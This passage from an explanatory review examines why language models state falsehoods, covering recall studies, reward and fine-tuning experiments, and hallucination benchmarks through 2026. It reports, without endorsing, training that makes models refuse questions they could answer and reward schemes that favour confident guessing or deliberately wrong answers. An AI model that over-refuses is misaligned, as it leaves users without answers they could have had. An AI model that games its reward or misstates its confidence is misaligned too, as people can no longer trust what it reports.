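The last test checked whether false answers could be predicted before the model wrote anything. A simple statistical model used the language model's internal numbers at the end of each prompt to predict how often that prompt would lead to a false answer. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.78 overall, but no reliable correlation within single categories, such as prompts with false premises. The statistical model had probably learned to distinguish types of prompt, some of which lead to false answers more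 often than others.

The study supports the modest part of the commitment theory, that random sampling can decide between a true and a false answer when both are likely. It doesn't establish that falsehoods are harder for a model to abandon than truths, and it covers only one small model without assistant training.

### Stored facts that a question does not retrieve

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but can't retrieve (lost keys). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They didn't need to read the models' internal values, so they could include closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

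One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The test had two parts:

1. *Is the fact encoded?* The model saw the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. It either continued the text or answered a question about the missing name. Calderon and colleagues counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these two tasks.
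2. *Does the model know the fact?* The model answered four questions without the article. Two asked for the bassist and two asked for the band, in different wordings. The fact counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

The models gave eight responses to each question. In the first part, they had to answer directly. In the second, they answered once directly and once with "thinking", meaning they wrote out intermediate reasoning first.

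GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with it. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but a growing share of the remaining failures involved encoded facts.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall follows from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one question out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model that had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would appear to encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though it was equally good at both parts of the test. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others,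 so the definitions alone would produce a smaller gap than in this example. The article's opening may also help a model guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that were easy to guess.

Other results depend less on these definitions. Most models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the article gave a fact, for example by naming the bassist and asking for the band. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder, so the models could recognize answers they had failed to produce. This is hard to explain if the reversed fact is missing from the model.

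Rare facts show a similar difference. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most-visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

With thinking, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking helps a model find what it has stored, since none of the questions needed several steps of reasoning. The models' correct answers also became more consistent, which suggests to them that thinking does not merely produce more varied answers, some of them right by luck. However, the encoded facts may have been easier in general, and so closer to the 50% threshold before the models began to think.

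Overall, this is good evidence for failed recall, at least for facts in Wikipedia. It is weaker evidence for facts like the birthplace of someone who appears in one obscure document or none, which the models may well not have stored. It also doesn't explain why the models gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. They almost never abstained, but the prompts had told them to reply only with an answer.

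### Errors made with high certainty

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the group behind *HACK*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer, to test whether failed recall leaves the model uncertain. The researchers first selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, under both greedy decoding and sampling. They then put each question into a different setting and kept the cases in which greedy decoding now gave a wrong answer. Finally, they measured how certain the model was of that answer.

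One setting was a message from a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. Neither contained false information about the question, and both included an example question with its correct answer.

The researchers used three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and the spread of meanings among sampled answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the high-certainty side. In the child setting, about a fifth of a Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Certainty in wrong answers was as high for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model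 as for the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly higher.

Simhi and colleagues checked whether these errors were just noise by comparing the two settings. For Llama 3.1 on one set of questions, 27% of the high-certainty errors that occurred in either setting occurred in both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%. So particular questions tend to produce confident errors in both settings.

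Like the group's later findings, these errors point to failed recall. They also show that a model can fail to recall a fact without its probabilities showing any uncertainty.

The Alice and Bob setting is weaker evidence than the child setting. It describes Alice as the smarter student but has Bob answer the questions. It also mentions that he needs only two out of four to pass and that guessing is better than leaving a blank. A prediction of what Bob would write could therefore reasonably include mistakes. This objection hardly applies to the child asking for help, since nothing in that message suggests that the reply should be wrong.

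### Associations that outweigh the right answer

A model may also fail to recall a fact because some words in the prompt point strongly to a different answer. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, developed a theory of errors around this idea. Their main example is a prompt about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description, but the open model OLMo-7B tended to pick more famous singers who don't. Adding "He never watched the Lion King" raised the probability of Elton John, who wrote songs for that film, even though the sentence denies a connection with it.

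Sun and colleagues call a set of words in a fixed order a subsequence, even if other words stand between them. They measure how strongly a subsequence s in the prompt is associated with a piece of output o as follows:

Ψ(o, s) = ln [ P(o in output | s in prompt) / P(o in output) ]

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of a model's outputs overall, but in 20% of its outputs for prompts that mention The Lion King. Then Ψ = ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3. A value of zero would mean that mentioning the film doesn't change how often the name appears.

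If the subsequences in a prompt are independent, their effects add up:

ln P(o in output | prompt) = Σₛ Ψ(o, s) + ln P(o in output)

When a false answer and a true one are equally common overall, the formula ranks the false answer higher if its associations with the prompt have the larger sum. The independence assumption is unrealistic because "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" are three subsequences of the same prompt, so the formula would count one clue three times. Sun and colleagues present this part as an intuition, not a rigorous account of real models.

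The researchers began with prompts that had led to a known false output and randomly replaced words to create hundreds of variations of each. A search program then looked for the subsequence that most reliably brought the same falsehood back. In the main test, they kept the half of each prompt's tokens that the program chose and filled the gaps in several ways, including with random tokens. The original falsehood returned 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% for OLMo. When other methods chose the tokens, the highest rates were 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively.

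In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a scientific paper and given only its web address. It described a different paper, a famous one about Adam, a method for training neural networks. It named the Adam paper again when most of the address was kept but the rest of the prompt was replaced with random characters or a sentence about a cat, so its answer evidently depended little on the question.

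OLMo's training data is public, so Sun and colleagues could also check where such associations came from. For each trigger, they calculated the share of training documents containing it that also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the falsehood. The correlation doesn't prove that those documents caused the errors, but few studies link particular false outputs to the training text at all.

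These results fit the version of failed recall in which the parameters store Lille but Lyon has the stronger association. They could also explain why high-certainty errors recur on the same questions. The theory is less useful for choosing between explanations, because Sun and colleagues can describe almost any error in its terms. They attribute an error to randomness in decoding when no association is strong, and to snowballing when an earlier false statement strengthens the wrong association. Their explanation for errors about facts that are rare in the training text is that the model learns only weak associations with them, which is close to the statistical account.

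### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

A model that can't retrieve a fact could still answer "I don't know." In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a circuit in Claude (a group of connected internal features) that helps produce this answer and is active by default. When Claude recognizes a person or thing, a "known entity" feature switches the circuit off. The researchers suggested that hallucinations often occur when the feature does this by mistake. In the Lille example, the woman's name might be familiar enough to switch off the default, leaving the model to name a city even though it can't reliably retrieve her birthplace.

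Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They then searched the models' internal values with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a long list of numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a nonexistent Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

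The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also led the model to refuse a question about a famous basketball player.
- Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.
- Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model had refused to answer, but with the feature strengthened it invented an answer.

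Ferrando and colleagues compared these changes with changes to randomly chosen features, so the effects are unlikely to come merely from disturbing the model. But the changes were about twice the size of the model's normal internal values, and their effects were weaker in the larger models. The experiments show that the features can cause refusals and invented answers, but not how many hallucinations in ordinary use have this cause. The Anthropic researchers' answer to that question is a hypothesis.

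The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar may therefore have trouble retrieving a stored fact, as well as being more likely to refuse.

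Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Training as an assistant apparently put an existing signal to a new use. This is relevant to the rewarded-guessing account because it means small models already have some of the information they would need to abstain, though they don't always use it. When the researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes". In a chat model, another feature was typically more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Comparing its activity before one right and one wrong answer identified the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

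The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model has a clear internal representation of whether a question has an answer, but this is separate from its tendency to abstain. Such a model could represent a question as unanswerable and still answer it. The rewarded-guessing account would predict this, although measuring a finished model can't show which part of its training produced the behaviour.

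## Experiments that change the training data or the reward

To find out which part of a model's training leads it to answer falsely, researchers train copies of the model on different data or with different rewards, then compare how often the copies state falsehoods. If nothing else differs between the copies, the change in data or reward must have caused any difference in that rate. Most of these experiments use small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

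### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Assistant training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Some of these answers contain facts that the base model never learned. If it never learned an obscure person's birthplace, for example, training it on an answer that gives the birthplace teaches it to name a city without any basis. Several researchers suspected that such training teaches models to make things up.

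Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each factual question with ten different prompts, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, and as highly known if every greedy answer was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts.

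The model learned the unknown facts slowly. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of them and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all. A copy trained only on unknown facts then answered just 55.8% of highly known test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point. A copy trained only on highly known facts still scored 98.4%. Across all the training sets, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

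accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. When the model has learned every fact in the set, a set of only known facts gives 44.2%, and a set split evenly between known and unknown facts gives 36.4%.

Learning new facts can make a model wrong about old ones, but not necessarily because it learns to guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared three explanations: the model learns to guess, it runs out of room to store facts, or new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model which countries various invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers,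 such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds train the model to give answers it has no basis for, and both take up room. But a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for the same number of facts about places with random identifiers.

Partly realistic names caused intermediate losses. With ten thousand facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the model's internal values for the invented names became more similar to those for real cities. Kaplan and his co-authors explain this with a model of memory in which learning a fact about one place changes the scores of answers about another in proportion to the overlap between the two places' internal values. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" as the answer for Milan.

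Penalizing the model when its next-token distributions drifted from those of a copy saved early in training prevented most of the damage. In the main experiment with real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on old facts by about 15 points, while this method lowered it by about 2, with almost no loss in learning the new ones. The problem was milder with ordinary instruction data, where standard fine-tuning left accuracy 7.4 points below the best level in any run but only 2.6 points below where the model had started.

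This is good evidence for interference. But the model could answer every old-fact question in the test before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to attempt questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that it does, because fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in the unfamiliar examples they were trained on.

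### Rewarding only right answers

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The simplest reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is how tests are usually graded.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models this way on maths problems. They then gave the models problems with essential information missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. One problem was to find the number someone had erased from a list, but it left out where the list began. After training, none of the four models refused more than 8% of the unanswerable maths problems, and refusal rates had fallen by more than 80% in some cases.

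This reward also favours concentrating probability on the model's best guess. Suppose probabilities like the 50–30–20 split in the Lille example match how often such guesses are right. Sampling then gives the right answer 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time, while always naming the most probable city gives it 50% of the time. Moving all the probability to that city therefore raises the expected reward, although the evidence for it has not changed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a shift in this direction during training with a right-or-wrong reward. The average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became overconfident even in wrong answers.

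### Making abstention worth more than an error

The most direct test of the rewarded-guessing account is to change only the value of "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards on the same questions:

- *Right or wrong:* +1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else.
- *Three-way:* +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer.

Their training method scores each response relative to the others the model gave to the same question:

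advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. Under the first reward, both earn −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Under the three-way reward, the wrong answer earns −1 and the abstention earns 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and the abstention has an advantage of +1.

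Wei and his co-authors trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the average results when the models had no documents to consult; the remaining responses were abstentions:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 61.4% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 78.7% | 21.3% |
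| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for questions the model always got wrong | 33.5% | 19.9% | 11.3% | 9.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 70.6% | 28.6% |
| Three-way reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 12.9% | 18.6% |

The three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half, while its share of right answers hardly changed. The model had therefore learned to abstain where it used to be wrong, rather than become more knowledgeable. The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention and produced more wrong answers than before. Because the two trained copies differed only in the reward, this is strong evidence that rewards affect how often a model states a falsehood when it doesn't know the answer. It is weaker evidence about why the original Llama guessed, since a new reward can suppress errors that an old reward didn't cause.

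Fine-tuning on correct answers also stopped the model from abstaining and raised its share of wrong answers. This supports the suspicion that example answers can teach a model to guess, although interference better explains why it forgets old facts.

The three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 percentage points for Llama and 10 for Qwen, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining when Llama had documents to consult. On CRAG, raising it from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 increased abstentions from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%. The second increase was a poor trade because it removed more right answers than wrong ones.

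### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

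The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists developed for judging forecasts. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest, at p², when q = p. In the Lille example, the expected reward is 0.25 for "Lyon, 50%", 0 for "Lyon, 100%" and 0.09 for "Lille, 30%". The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the probability that it is right.

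Some penalties for bad confidence give the model a reason to be wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, "Lyon, 50%" would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a right-or-wrong reward on questions that require linking several facts. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 without it. On maths, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.26, again with nearly equal accuracy.

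RLCR doesn't itself reduce the number of wrong answers. A model with 62.1% accuracy still gets 37.9% of questions wrong, but a program can use the model's stated confidence to withhold doubtful answers.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the penalty that Kalai and his co-authors proposed, t/(1 − t), and stated a different threshold t in each prompt. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and abstained too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state its confidence. They also rescaled the penalty scheme and averaged it over all thresholds, which gave the same formula as RLCR, and this version worked much better. The first version's failure casts doubt on whether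 stating a penalty is enough to teach a model to adjust to it, but it came from preliminary experiments with one small model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a newer way to train models to follow a confidence target in the prompt.

### When a penalty silences the model

Penalizing errors can make a model refuse questions that it could answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain this with a model that first chooses whether to answer and does so with probability a. The strength of the training signal for that choice is proportional to

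a × (1 − a)

At a = 0.5 this is 0.25, but at a = 0.001 it is only about 0.001. If most questions in the training set are too hard, answering loses points on average and a falls. The model's tendency to refuse is partly shared across questions, so a also falls for the easy ones. By then the model rarely answers, so right answers to easy questions are unlikely to reverse the trend. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but its effect shrinks by the same factor.

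Che and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 500 questions that the model answered correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering these questions fell from essentially 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

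The researchers deliberately built a training set on which answering everything would lose points. They suggest that *TruthRL* avoided the collapse because its data probably did not meet this condition. That may be true when the models were given documents. But without documents, Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 42.8% of CRAG's test questions right and 57.2% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points under the three-way reward too. The collapse must therefore depend on more than the average score, which is consistent with the theory.

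*KARL* (2026) describes the same problem, an "abstention trap" early in training. Many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain before it finds the right answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the reward for abstaining to each question. The basic reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated chance that the model would answer correctly, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if p is below one half.

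*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. The model's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it abstained on 41% of questions. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model so rarely said "I don't know" that there were almost no abstentions to reward.

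Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, as in RLCR, and applying a threshold only after training. They give correctness more weight than RLCR does. In RLCR's formula, where q is the stated confidence, a small increase in the chance of being right raises the expected reward by 2q times that increase, so the reward doesn't rise when q is zero.

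### New topics and long answers

The three-way reward reduced wrong answers on all three question sets that *TruthRL* left out of training, so the model had learned more than which training questions to refuse. On school maths problems, the reward cut Llama's errors from 16.3% to 12.7% without lowering accuracy. The copy that learned from examples when to abstain refused 91.3% of the same problems. This fits earlier findings, cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), that abstention learned from examples often transfers poorly.

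Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their maths training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing them. One Qwen model's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, rose from 9% to 99%. The model may also have started refusing factual questions it could answer, but the test couldn't detect this because all its answerable questions were about maths. The model's maths accuracy fell by up to 7 percentage points, depending on the test.

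Calibration carries over only partly to questions outside the training data. On six sets of such questions, RLCR's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.03 for RLCR on familiar questions. Wu's model, trained on maths, answered far fewer obscure factual questions correctly than Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but was about as well calibrated on them, so knowing a fact and estimating the chance of being right about it are evidently separable skills.

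There is much less evidence about long answers. A biography may contain twenty claims, and one reward for the whole text doesn't show which were false. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, one safe sentence scores better than a detailed biography with a single mistake. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that adds credit for detail and relevance to prevent this. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both the truth of the claims and how many of the relevant facts they cover.

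Rewarding a model for the number of true claims creates the opposite incentive, to add doubtful claims because some may be true. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. If each true claim added one point and every claim, true or false, subtracted half a point, including a claim would raise the expected score only if it had more than a 50% chance of being true.

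Wu and colleagues also had their model flag individual doubtful steps in maths solutions. On a logarithmic scale where zero means no improvement, the ratio of right to wrong content improved by 0.183 when the model flagged single steps and by 0.806 when it could reject whole answers. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports better results than *TruthRL* on short questions but leaves long answers to future work.

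### How assistant training narrows the choice of words

Assistant training also makes outputs less varied, which researchers call mode collapse. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the Branching Factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. For outputs Y of N tokens in response to a prompt x, it is

B = exp( H(Y | x) / N )

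H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. For a single token, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The 50–30–20 split between Lyon, Lille and Nice has an entropy of 1.03, so B = exp(1.03), or about 2.8. This is equivalent to a choice among about 2.8 equally likely cities. If the other four tokens of "She was born in Lyon" were certain, B for the whole sentence would be exp(1.03/5), or about 1.2. The Branching Factor of a sentence can therefore be low even when the model is uncertain about the word that matters. Average token probability has the same limitation.

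Yang and his co-authors compared base and assistant versions of several open models. The base versions usually had a Branching Factor two to five times as high. At the start of an answer, it could be ten times as high, for example 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the assistant.

In both versions, the Branching Factor also tended to fall as the text grew longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens, the Branching Factor jumped and then fell again. Yang and colleagues conclude that models narrow their options as they continue their own text, with or without assistant training. That fits the commitment theory, though a fall in the average doesn't show that the model has settled on any particular fact.

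They also report that a reasoning model's accuracy dropped when they cut its answers off after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new endings, and that it dropped more at 200 tokens. They take this as a sign of commitment, but it probably comes from some difference in how they sampled or selected the texts. If a model samples both the beginning and the new ending by the same rule, the new answers should be right as often as the old ones on average, however committed the model is.

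Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows the outputs most. In the open OLMo-2 models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the Branching Factor for story writing by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 14.9% in the 13-billion one. The next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, reduced it by 20.5% and 25.6%, respectively. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can make outputs either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

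One likely cause is that people who rate answers tend to prefer typical wording, even when the answers are equally correct. A model that learns their preferences perfectly would learn this one too. Yang and colleagues propose that assistant training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few plausible continuations. To test this, they let a small assistant model supply single words whenever a large base model was unsure how to continue. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's Branching Factor fell. The result supports their proposal, but some of the fall may have come from replacing words where the base model was unsure.

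Assistant training seems to narrow a model's answers as well as its wording, and the narrower answers matter more for truth. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in which the answers to 40% to 79% of the questions all fell into one group after assistant training. Asking one of these questions again reveals no uncertainty, even if the base model divided its probability among several answers.

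## What deployed models show

The training experiments mostly used small open models. Commercial chatbots run on much larger models, and their developers disclose little about the training. But outsiders can ask the chatbots questions and count how often they answer correctly, answer falsely or abstain.

### Counting wrong answers and abstentions

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test designed for this purpose. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. Each question has one short, exact answer. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short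 ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

The models have no web search or other tools. Artificial Analysis instructs them to answer only if they are confident, and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model then grades the replies. If c replies are correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the three main measures are:

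accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scheme that Kalai and his co-authors proposed. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so this model would have ranked fourth.

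### The standings in December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%.

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so Fable answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. It did not correctly answer 100 − 79 = 21% of them, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, so the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%. Fable therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right, but to only about one in eight questions overall.

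The Gemini 4 models abstained much more. Fable 5.2, at different reasoning settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so every other model scored 64 or less. A model with a net score in that range and a 4% hallucination rate answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and it must have abstained or given a partial answer on most of the rest.

Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a 4% hallucination rate, so it answers 1.6% of all questions wrongly (4% of the remaining 40%). Its net score is 60 − 1.6 = 58.4, below Fable's 67. If the scoring deducted three points for a wrong answer instead of one, this model would score 60 − 3 × 1.6 = 55.2 and Fable 79 − 3 × 12 = 43.

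The hallucination rate and the share of false answers can also rank models differently, as the results from late 2025 show. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reports Artificial Analysis's results, and the others from Jackson and colleagues. The wrong answers follow from the other figures:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
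|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 88% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Gemini 3 Pro had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer false answers, because it answered more questions correctly, which left fewer it could get wrong.

For the same reason, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, its wrong answers would make up 12/20 of the questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 12/21, and the rate would rise from 57% to 60%. This also affects the firm's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in that ranking and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The change would therefore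 add 0.10 points through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate. The ranking gives credit for abstaining, as Kalai and his co-authors wanted the main benchmarks to do, but a penalty for each wrong answer would not lower a model's score when it learns something.

### Why the rates fell

Google's lowest hallucination rate is now about 4%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. The two figures come from different sets of questions, because version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy, leaving only 3,000. But removing easy questions mainly lowers accuracy. If a model gets 53 of 100 questions right and Artificial Analysis removes 30 of those 53, its accuracy falls to 33% while its hallucination rate stays the same. Most of the drop from 88% to 4% must therefore come from changes in the models.

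The drop is strong evidence that a large commercial model can withhold most of the answers it would get wrong, at least when the prompt asks it to. Gemini 3 Pro received the same kind of instruction and mostly guessed anyway. Missing knowledge therefore does not force every model to Gemini's 88%.

The results tell us less about what caused the drop. Google does not seem to have said publicly what it changed. Rewarding the model for abstaining could produce such a drop, but so could training it on examples of suitable refusals or having it reason longer before answering. A new generation of models usually differs from the last in size, training data and several stages of training at once.

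Greater knowledge alone is unlikely to explain low hallucination rates. The Decoder reports that accuracy on the original test rose strongly with model size, but the hallucination rate did not fall. On the current leaderboard, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters. It presumably declines to answer most of these questions.

The test also can't show why a model abstained or answered wrongly on a particular question. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it, as frontier models still did with many Wikipedia facts. It may also have declined a question it could have answered. Artificial Analysis asks each question only once, so its scores don't show whether a model would repeat a wrong answer. The short answers also leave little room for a model to add false details that fit its first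 mistake.

### When the measurement changes

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post that gave its hallucination rate as 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the post and found that the rates had changed to 2% and 9.4% by 5:20 that afternoon, then back to 4.2% and 12.2% by the following evening.

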